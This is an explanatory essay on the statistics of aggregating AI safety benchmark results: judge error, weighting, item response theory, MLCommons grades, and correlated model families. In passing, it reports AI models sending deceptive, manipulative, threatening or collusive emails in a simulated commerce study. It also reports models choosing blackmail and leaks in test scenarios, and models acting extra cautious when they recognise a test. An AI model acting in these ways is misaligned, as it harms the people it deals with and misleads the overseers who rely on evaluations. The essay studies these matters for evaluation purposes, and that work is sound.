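Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The observed success rates are 46% and 60% if the judge has *t* = 76% and *f* = 16% on the first system, and *t* = 90% and *f* = 30% on the second. The judge's errors account for the whole gap. Earlier researchers noticed a real case, in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The judge's overall accuracy can't rule out this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting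 its error rates separately for each system.

The prompts may also be flawed. One large jailbreak study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, two were clearly allowed, and the other seven were borderline. Complying with such prompts raises a model's attack success rate even when the responses aren't harmful.

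### Direction and weights

Combining several safety tests into one score requires each test to be comparable across models, as well as decisions about direction, scale and weight. The tests don't all have to estimate the same probability. If they did, there would be little reason to run several.

An evaluator can subtract failure rates from 100% so that a higher score is better on every test, but a change that raises one score can still lower another. Many safety tests give a model credit for refusing harmful requests, while over-refusal tests give it credit for answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. A model that starts refusing more requests of both kinds will score higher on the former tests and lower on the latter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to measure the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless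 ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

The weights determine whether such an index rewards balance. Suppose a suite has four tests of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first four and 0% on the last, for a mean of 80%. A second model refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones, for a mean of 79%. The first model ranks higher even though it is useless. If the evaluator instead gives half the weight to each kind of request, the scores are 50% and 77.5%.

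### Scaling, and how one bad model can reorder the others

When tests have different units or very different spreads, evaluators often standardize the scores before averaging them. They subtract the mean across models from each result and divide by the standard deviation, so every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One model with an extreme score can enlarge a test's standard deviation so much that the differences among the other models' standardized scores almost disappear.

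In this invented example, an evaluator runs two tests on three models and later adds model D. All the results are failure rates, so lower is safer.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1 standardized, without D | Test 1 standardized, with D | Composite without D | Composite with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 11% | −1.22 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| B | 2% | 12% | 0.00 | −0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
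| C | 3% | 10% | 1.22 | −0.53 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| D | 50% | 11% | | 1.73 | | 0.87 |

Without model D, model A has the best composite score, and it fails a third as often as model C on test 1. Adding D, whose result on test 1 is far from both, shrinks A's standardized lead over C on that test from 2.45 to 0.10. On test 2, where D's result is ordinary, C's lead over A grows slightly, from 1.22 to 1.41. C therefore overtakes A in the composite, although neither model's results have changed. An average of ranks also depends on which models are in the table, but it shifts when models land between two rivals, not when one model is far from both.

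Rescaling each test so that its best model gets 0 and its worst gets 1 has the same effect. C's score on test 1 would fall from 1 to 0.04. Taking logarithms before standardizing weakens the effect, because the gap on test 1 then shrinks only from 2.42 to 0.74, but C still overtakes A.

Standardizing also gives every test the same influence, however little the models differ on it. A test on which all the models fail between 1.0% and 1.2% of the time counts as much as one on which they range from 1% to 50%. Without standardizing, the test with the widest range mostly determines the ranking. In the example, though, the unscaled means put A first with or without D. When the tests don't share a unit, the evaluator can compute each test's mean and standard deviation once, from a fixed set of models, and use the same values for every model added later.

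### Item response theory

A raw average treats every prompt in a test alike. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, instead estimates characteristics of each question (or item) and each test-taker at the same time. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, which contain 5,255 items. The researchers removed unanswered items and those on which every model had the same result, leaving 5,067.

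They used the two-parameter model, which gives the probability that a model responds safely to an item:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, which nobody observes directly. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the probability rises around that point. The log odds of a safe response, the logit from the previous section, are *a*(*θ* − *b*).

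An item's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the item contributes to estimating a model's ability. It is largest when the item is highly discriminating and the model has an even chance of passing it. The table shows three invented items, with abilities on a scale where 0 is about average for the models tested.

| Item | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) | Information at θ = 0 |
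|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 1.00 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 0.06 |
| a = 2, b = −3 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.97% | 0.01 |

The last item is as discriminating as the first but so easy that nearly every model passes it. It provides about a hundredth as much information as the first about a model of average ability.

The computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, which is hard with so few test-takers, whereas examinations for people may have thousands. To check how stable the discrimination estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and fitted each half separately. The 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised the share kept to 76%.

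### Near-duplicates and opposites

The researchers fitted the statistical model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between the eight estimates. This part of the study used the 134 language models with valid results on every item. One dimension accounted for 47% of the variance in the estimates, two for 69%, and three for 77%.

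Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for more than one dimension is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker, since some statistical criteria favoured two. The labels may also mislead. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it belongs to the truthfulness dimension along with TruthfulQA. Contextual harm consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by simple text matching, so the scoring method could explain part of what they share. The researchers say that the names summarize patterns in the data and aren't necessarily validated concepts.

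Two of the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, are close to being duplicates. The models' abilities on them have a correlation of 0.89. Including both in an average counts much the same behaviour twice. Suppose an evaluator averages standardized scores from these two and from a third test that is unrelated to either. Each has a third of the weight, but the composite's correlation with HarmBench is

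(1 + 0.89) / √(3 + 2 × 0.89) = 0.86

and its correlation with the third test is only 1/√4.78, or 0.46. Averaging the two refusal tests first, and then giving the result and the third test equal weight on a standardized scale, makes the correlations almost equal, at 0.69 with HarmBench and 0.71 with the third test.

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, correlate negatively with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.77 and −0.67), even though higher is better on all three tests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

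This affects how easily a short test can stand in for a composite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built seven composites and calculated the average correlation between the members of each. They then chose 25 items for each new model adaptively, picking each item in light of the model's earlier responses, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the full composite. Four of the seven show the pattern:

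| Composite | Average correlation between members | Rank correlation using 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Five tests of harm | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| All eight benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |

Across all seven composites, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.93. The sample is small, and two of the composites contain the same three tests with one score reversed.

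The pattern is also expected mathematically, because scores from opposing tests partly cancel, leaving the models close together on the composite. If the three refusal tests are standardized, the variance of their mean is 0.21 as scored and 0.85 with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. The noise from using only 25 items doesn't shrink along with the differences between models, so it changes their ranking more.

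Reversing OR-Bench-Hard therefore gives a more consistent score, but that score measures refusal strictness rather than safety, because it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests. The right composite depends on Nematallah's distinction, from the first section, between estimating one underlying value and scoring a set of different things. Tests used to estimate refusal strictness need to agree, so low correlations between them are a warning. If an evaluator wants a model that is both safe and useful, the tests don't need to agree, because they measure two different things. The evaluator then has to choose and defend a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

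Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any aggregate. A shorter post about the work, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, suggests asking whether another benchmark would distinguish models in a new way before including it.

### What a latent score gains and loses

Unlike a raw average, an estimated ability, often called a latent score, stays on the same scale when models have answered different items from a test. It also makes testing cheaper because fewer items are needed. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full AIR-Bench 2024 results using only six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694.

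Unlike a raw average, the fitted model can also flag suspicious response patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prompted AI models to be extra cautious only in their weakest category of harm, as a model might be if it recognized a test. The check caught 90% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Latent scores can also separate models near the top of a scale. On a benchmark of human-written attacks from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues found that these models' abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and that models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart. Some of this separation is possible without item response theory. On a 1,000-item test, those scores mean 43 failures and one failure, with logits of 3.1 and 6.9, so comparing the failure rates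 as a ratio would also show a large difference.

The main information lost in a latent score is the severity of failures. In the two-parameter model, if a model has answered every item, its responses affect its estimated ability only through the sum of the discriminations of the items it passed. Suppose one model's only failure is to explain how to make a nerve agent, and another's is to write a mildly insulting joke. If the two items have the same discrimination, the models get the same latent score. A raw average also ignores severity, but an evaluator can correct this by weighting the items by severity. A latent score weights items by how well they separate models, which need not correspond to how severe a failure would be. Spagliardi and colleagues also convert graded judgements of severity into safe or unsafe before fitting, and they list the lost information as a limitation.

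Choosing items for a short test makes the problem worse. Nearly every model may refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, so that request, like the easy item in the table above, gives little information about ordinary models. A procedure that picks the most informative items will usually leave it out, and if every model refuses it, the researchers remove it before fitting anything. Leaving it out makes sense for ranking the models they have, but the item could have caught a later model that complies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that even when a reduced test reproduces the full benchmark's results, its items may not remain informative for future models. An evaluator who uses a short test for the ranking can still run the most serious items on every model and report any failures separately.

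A latent score is also harder to interpret. A failure rate of 2% means 20 failures in 1,000 items, but an ability of 1 means only that a model is above the average of the models in the study. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models were tested. They also doubt that safety is a single trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

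### How MLCommons gives one grade

MLCommons, an organization that develops AI benchmarks with companies and academics, publishes a combined safety grade meant for nonspecialists. Its benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025), sends a chat system 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. An ensemble of AI models then classifies each response by whether it violates a written standard. The overall grade depends on the percentage of all 12,000 responses that violate the standard.

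| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's rate |

The reference comes from the two best-performing systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses whichever of the two has the higher violation rate, overall and in each hazard. Scaling by a reference in this way avoids the problem in the four-model example, because adding a terrible system can't change other systems' grades. But if small open models improve, the reference can improve too, and a system that hasn't changed may drop from Good to Fair. The ratio also has no finite value in a hazard where the reference system never fails.

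Every hazard has the same number of prompts, so the overall rate is a simple average of the rates for each hazard. A response that gives medical advice without a disclaimer therefore counts as much as one that helps build a chemical weapon. A system could earn Excellent with 12 violating responses even if all 12 were about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a failure rate of 1.2% in that hazard.

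*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which graded seven hazards separately and used the worst grade as the overall grade. The stated reason was to avoid overstating a system's safety. In that version, the reference model gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the prompts about weapons. A rate of 1.2% would be four times that, so the hazard grade would be Poor on the newer scale. The same system would be Excellent if MLCommons pooled the responses and Poor if it took the worst hazard.

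Taking the worst grade also suited the older data, in which 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts (63%) were about hate. A score pooled across all responses would have mostly reflected performance on those prompts. However, the worst grade doesn't change when a model improves only on other hazards. The current version still publishes a grade for each hazard next to the overall one, so readers can see which hazards a model handles poorly.

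The scale counts only violating responses, so a system that refused every prompt would qualify for a grade of Excellent. Over-refusal tests are meant to catch such systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good result doesn't mean a system is safe, only that the tests haven't found critical weaknesses.

Errors by the AI evaluators affect the grades too. The developers designed the evaluators to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe responses. *AILuminate* argues that this matters less for the grades because the reference system's score has the same bias. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula shows two limits to that argument. The evaluators may make errors at different rates on the two systems, and even equal error rates pull the ratio of the systems' violation rates towards 1. Suppose the evaluators catch every violation but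 flag 2% of safe responses. If a system's true violation rate is 0.25% and the reference's is 1%, the observed rates are 2.2% and 3.0%. The ratio is then 0.75 instead of 0.25, so the grade is Good instead of Very Good.

A bias shared across systems does not cancel out when scores are compared with the fixed threshold for Excellent. If the evaluators wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of safe responses, even a system that never violated the standard would be expected to miss Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that none of the systems it tested received Excellent for safety and that three received Very Good.

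## Do models from the same family count as separate evidence?

Item response theory and the correlations in earlier sections treat each model as an independent observation. Models from one family are rarely independent, because they share training data, safety training and sometimes starting weights, so a weakness in one often appears in the others. Eighteen models from eight developers can therefore be much weaker evidence than 18 unrelated models, and a single family can create a correlation between two tests.

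### How alike are related models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models agree when both are wrong. Among the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average pair agreed 60% of the time in such cases, roughly double the baseline or more. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other's language model, agreed 97% of the time. Pairs agreed more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or if both models were highly accurate.

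Sometimes two names refer to what looks like one model. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models. Two of them, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, made identical choices on all 214 questions that both had answered, so the researchers concluded that they had only 19 distinct models.

Grouping models by developer can miss relationships between them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that compare two models' weights, and confirms that Mistral's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. A table grouped by developer would put these two models in different families. The tests require access to the weights, which many developers don't publish.

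Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *k* equally good forecasters have errors that all correlate at *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

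k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. With three models and the study's mean correlation of 0.77, that is 1.2 forecasters.

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. They apply it to people sampled in groups, such as households, where *k* is the group size and *r* is how alike the members are. Suppose an evaluator averages the failure rates of 18 models from six families of three. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 2, and the average is as precise as one taken over nine independent models. If the models in each family are identical, it is as precise as one taken over six.

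For a correlation between two tests, the reduction in effective sample size depends on how similar models from the same family are on both tests. As a rough rule, *r* in the formula becomes the product of the two tests' *r* values. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the 18 models count as 12 independent ones. If models from the same family resemble each other on only one test, the reduction is small.

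### A correlation can reverse within families

In this invented example, nine models from three families take two tests.

| Family | Failure rates on test 1 | Failure rates on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1%, 2%, 3% | 3%, 2%, 1% |
| Q | 11%, 12%, 13% | 13%, 12%, 11% |
| R | 21%, 22%, 23% | 23%, 22%, 21% |

Across all nine models, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is 0.80. Within each family, both are −1. The high overall correlations come from the gaps between families. Family R does badly on both tests and family P does well on both, but within each family, the model that is safest on one test is the least safe on the other. Someone choosing a developer could therefore rely on either test, but someone choosing between two models from family R shouldn't assume that the better model on test 1 is also better on test 2.

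Sheahan and Carroll's correlation of 0.973 between WildChat and Petri scores covers 11 models from at most four developers. Some of the agreement may reflect differences between developers, and a single correlation across all models can't show how much.

### The audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit, examined whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer is choosing a model. The auditors ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. Six of the models were from OpenAI, and three each were from Meta, Mistral and Qwen.

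- R-Judge shows the model 571 records of what agents have done and asks whether each is unsafe.
- InjecAgent is the test of planted instructions that Li, Fung and colleagues also used. The audit ran 300 of its items.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out 44 harmful tasks that take several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to planted instructions, but only five models completed it, too few for a useful correlation.

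Eighteen models from eight developers had usable results on the first three. On R-Judge's official score, F1, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, more than five of the 21 real models. To compare benchmarks, the auditors mainly used specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. They scored every test so that higher is better.

With the first seven models, the Spearman correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64. This looked like a trade-off, where models that refused more harmful tasks also judged more harmless records unsafe. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

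Seven models are too few to establish such a trade-off. Two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate at 0.64 or more, positively or negatively, about one time in seven. When the auditors drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Another early result weakened in the same way. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

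The +0.02 isn't reliable either. When the auditors left out one developer at a time, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Recalculating from their listed scores shows that leaving out OpenAI gives the lower figure and leaving out Meta gives the higher one. The data give no good evidence of a trade-off, but they don't show that the two tests are unrelated.

The three benchmarks rank these models differently. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89, and the lowest R-Judge specificity, at 0.04. The choice of test items probably does not explain the disagreement, because two random halves of the same benchmark ranked the models almost identically. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, and AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak models.

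Low agreement is common among safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) sorted 56 benchmarks by the concept they are meant to test. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models consistently, while benchmarks for the same safety concept did not. The paper does not treat this as proof that the safety tests are badly made, because many safety concepts may have several distinct parts.

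### Three Llama models create a correlation

The same 18 models show how one family can affect a correlation. The table gives each developer's average R-Judge specificity and average InjecAgent robustness, which is one minus the attack success rate.

| Developer | Models | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
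| Mistral | 3 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Google | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Across the 18 individual models, the Pearson correlation is 0.62, which might suggest that the two tests measure something in common. The next table leaves out one developer at a time.

| Left out | Models remaining | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
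| Nobody | 18 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Meta | 15 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Mistral | 15 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Amazon | 16 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Any one of the other four | 17 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.45 |

The correlation disappears without Meta's three Llama models. They account for 85% of the sum in the numerator of Pearson's formula because all three score far below average on both tests.

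Using ranks reduces the effect from 0.62 to 0.37. A single outlier can occupy only one low rank, but the Llama models occupy the bottom three for specificity and three of the bottom four for robustness, and they account for 89% of the sum in Spearman's formula. Rank correlation therefore protects less against several related outliers than against one.

Within families, the correlation between the two tests is different again, at −0.21 after subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. This estimate is weak because only four of the developers have more than one model. The correlation is close to zero among OpenAI's six models, −0.46 among Meta's three and −0.98 among Mistral's three, while Amazon's two models score in the same order on both tests. Overall, these results don't suggest that the model that does better on one test within a family also does better on the other.

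Part of the shared weakness may come from how the benchmark handles invalid responses. The robustness score excludes them, and Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response to only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent items. If every invalid response counted as safe, its score would rise from 0.32 to 0.74. Counting invalid responses as safe for all 18 models lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.62 to 0.42.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.30 between the two benchmarks for the 21 models that completed both. Leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from 0.03 to 0.48. The Llama results are still real, so an accurate summary would report that Meta's models did badly on both benchmarks and that the other 15 models show no relationship between the two.

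### Leaving out and resampling developers

Leaving out one family at a time needs no extra data and shows which family affects the result most. However, if two developers' models shared the same weakness, the correlation would persist when either developer was left out, and the result would look stable. The range of results also isn't a confidence interval, and the sample shrinks by different amounts, since leaving out OpenAI removes a third of the models and leaving out Google removes one.

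An analyst can calculate an interval for the correlation by resampling whole developers. In an ordinary bootstrap, the analyst draws models at random from the table, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then recalculates the correlation. The analyst repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A cluster bootstrap follows the same steps but draws developers instead of models, including all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn. Some developers appear more than once in a sample and others not at all, so the interval reflects how much the correlation depends on which developers are in the table.

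In the Llama example, a sample of eight developers leaves out Meta with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%. The correlation is typically near zero in samples without Meta and clearly positive in most of the others. The 95% interval therefore includes zero, although the correlation across the 18 models is 0.62.

Resampling eight developers can produce only 6,435 distinct samples, few enough for the auditors to calculate the result for every one. In one comparison, they asked whether AgentHarm safety was more closely related to resisting jailbreaks than to avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference between the two correlations was 0.59. Its interval excluded zero when they resampled models (0.07 to 1.10) but not when they resampled developers (0.00 to 1.10).

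The main limit is the small number of developers. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard clustering corrections. They note that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. The audit has eight or nine developers, depending on the comparison, so its intervals are rough. The developers also aren't a random sample from a larger population, and the auditors present the intervals as a sensitivity check.

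### Family averages can hide most of the variation

Another remedy is to average each family's results and treat the family as one observation. This stops a developer from gaining influence by releasing more models. In the Llama example, the eight developer averages have a Pearson correlation of 0.63, no lower than before, because Meta's average is still far from the others, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.02. Both averaging and ranking were needed to bring the correlation this low, because averaging leaves Meta with one bottom rank instead of three, and ranking limits how much that rank can affect the result.

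Averages are a poor summary when models in the same family behave very differently. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for one simulated year. The models could email one another, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. They sent 2,583 emails over 20 runs. An AI judge that wasn't told which model wrote each email, together with automatic checks against the simulator's records, classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude.

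| Developer | Models | Average misalignment rate | Standard deviation within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |

The average standard deviation within families was 10.04 percentage points, while the standard deviation between the three family averages was 2.17. The study left xAI out of this comparison because it had only one model. Individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, so a table of family averages would leave out most of the variation. Li, Acquisti and colleagues conclude that the developer isn't the main factor in a model's rate.

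Comparing 10.04 with 2.17 exaggerates the contrast, because averages vary less than the values that go into them. Even if the developer made no difference, averages of three to five models with this much spread would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The observed 2.17 is lower, so the conclusion holds, though it is based on only three families. Some of the spread within families is also noise, since one model sent only 21 emails.

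A fairer comparison uses the share of the total variation that lies between families. For the vending-machine businesses, this share is about 4%, while sorting the 12 models at random into three groups of the same sizes would give 18% on average. In the audit, it is 83% for R-Judge specificity and 79% for InjecAgent robustness, while random sorting would give 41%. Models from the same family were therefore very similar on the audit's two tests but not in the emails. How much independent evidence a family provides depends on the test, so an evaluator has to measure it each time.

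### Multilevel models

A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects model, estimates both kinds of variation together. In its simplest form,

model's score = overall average + family effect + model's own effect

The analyst assumes that the family effects come from a distribution with variance τ² and the models' own effects from one with variance σ². The *r* in the design effect is then τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families.

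The method treats a family's average as partly chance and pulls it towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. For a family with *n* models, the estimated family effect is the gap between the two averages multiplied by

nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, a family with one model keeps half of its gap and a family with six keeps six-sevenths. A single result from a new developer therefore moves the estimate less than six consistent results from an established one.

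With two tests, the analyst can estimate one correlation between family effects and another between the models' own effects. *Computational Typology* (2025) does this for human languages, which have the same problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. It tests whether a language's use of prefixes or suffixes is correlated with whether words like "in" come before or after the noun. The correlation was clearly positive across language families, but the results were inconclusive within them. A language with no known relatives counts as its own family, as a developer's only model would in a safety table.

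*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies partial pooling to evaluation results for AI agents. Its statistical model covers 54 language models, nine benchmarks and 13 scaffolds (the software that connects a language model to its tools). It includes a term for language models that do unusually well or badly on one benchmark. Partial pooling helps because many combinations of language model, benchmark and scaffold have few results.

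Li, Acquisti and colleagues used a multilevel model to test whether agents repay bad behaviour. If at least one of the last five emails an agent received from a competitor was misaligned, the odds that its next email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. That estimate assumes that an agent's general tendency to misbehave is unrelated to how often it receives misaligned emails, and the data contradicted this assumption. When the researchers compared each agent only with itself in the same run, the odds ratio fell to 1.42 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.89), so some of the original association came from differences between agents.

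These statistical models still need enough families, and enough members in each. In the Llama example, four of the eight developers have only one model, so those four provide no information about variation within a family. The estimate of τ² would be based on eight developers, one of them far from the rest, and would depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the distribution. In some of Li, Acquisti and colleagues' fits, the estimated variance between agents within a run was zero, which reduced the analysis to a simpler one.

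### General capability as a shared cause

Unrelated models can also resemble each other because they are about equally capable. If more capable models do better on two safety tests, the tests will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to measure how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests, and standardized the scores on each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models. This sum, the first principal component, captured 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored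 so that higher is safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
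| WMDP, chemical | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the researchers regarded anything below 0.40 as low. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A developer can raise its score on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

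Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Failures on a benchmark with a high correlation can still be harmful, since a false statement misleads a user whether the model lacked knowledge or honesty. The correlation matters more to someone judging whether a new safety technique worked, because a more capable model might have scored better without the technique.

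A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on the choice of metric. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with one common measure, the Brier score, but only 0.20 with another, root mean square calibration error. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so an accurate model does well on it even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 0.16 using specificity but 0.71 using balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for spotting unsafe records.

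### Safety scores after adjusting for capability

The auditors went a step further and asked what the safety scores could predict beyond capability. They measured capability as the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then used a partial rank correlation, which compares two rankings after removing what capability explains in each:

1. Rank the models on the safety score, on the outcome and on capability.
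2. Fit a straight line that predicts the safety rank from the capability rank, and another that predicts the outcome rank.
3. For each model, calculate how far its actual ranks are above or below the two predictions.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these two sets of differences.

An older version leaves out the second ranking in step 4 and has a simple formula. If the safety score and the outcome have a rank correlation of *r*, and their correlations with capability are *a* and *b*, the partial correlation is

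(r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Suppose *r* is 0.5. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.02, so capability accounts for nearly all of the relationship. If both are 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.45. The two versions gave similar results in the audit.

The audit used three outcomes: success on ordinary customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The first column of figures in the table gives the correlation between capability and each outcome, and the other columns give partial correlations.

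| Outcome | Capability, unadjusted | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The only clear partial correlation is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, at 0.72. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the auditors treat the correlation as evidence that they measure the same behaviour, which is narrower than safety in general. Resampling developers gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

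The other partial correlations could be zero or fairly large. With 18 models, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.62 or more.

The correlation of −0.44 suggests that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks, but it depended on which models the auditors tested. They later added 19 newer models, and the correlation was 0.07 among those 19 and −0.16 across all 40. Among models from the same developer, the correlation ranged from −1.00 for Mistral's four models to 0.71 for Anthropic's five, with a weighted average of −0.14. Groups this small easily produce extreme values, since two unrelated rankings of four models are exactly opposite one time in 24.

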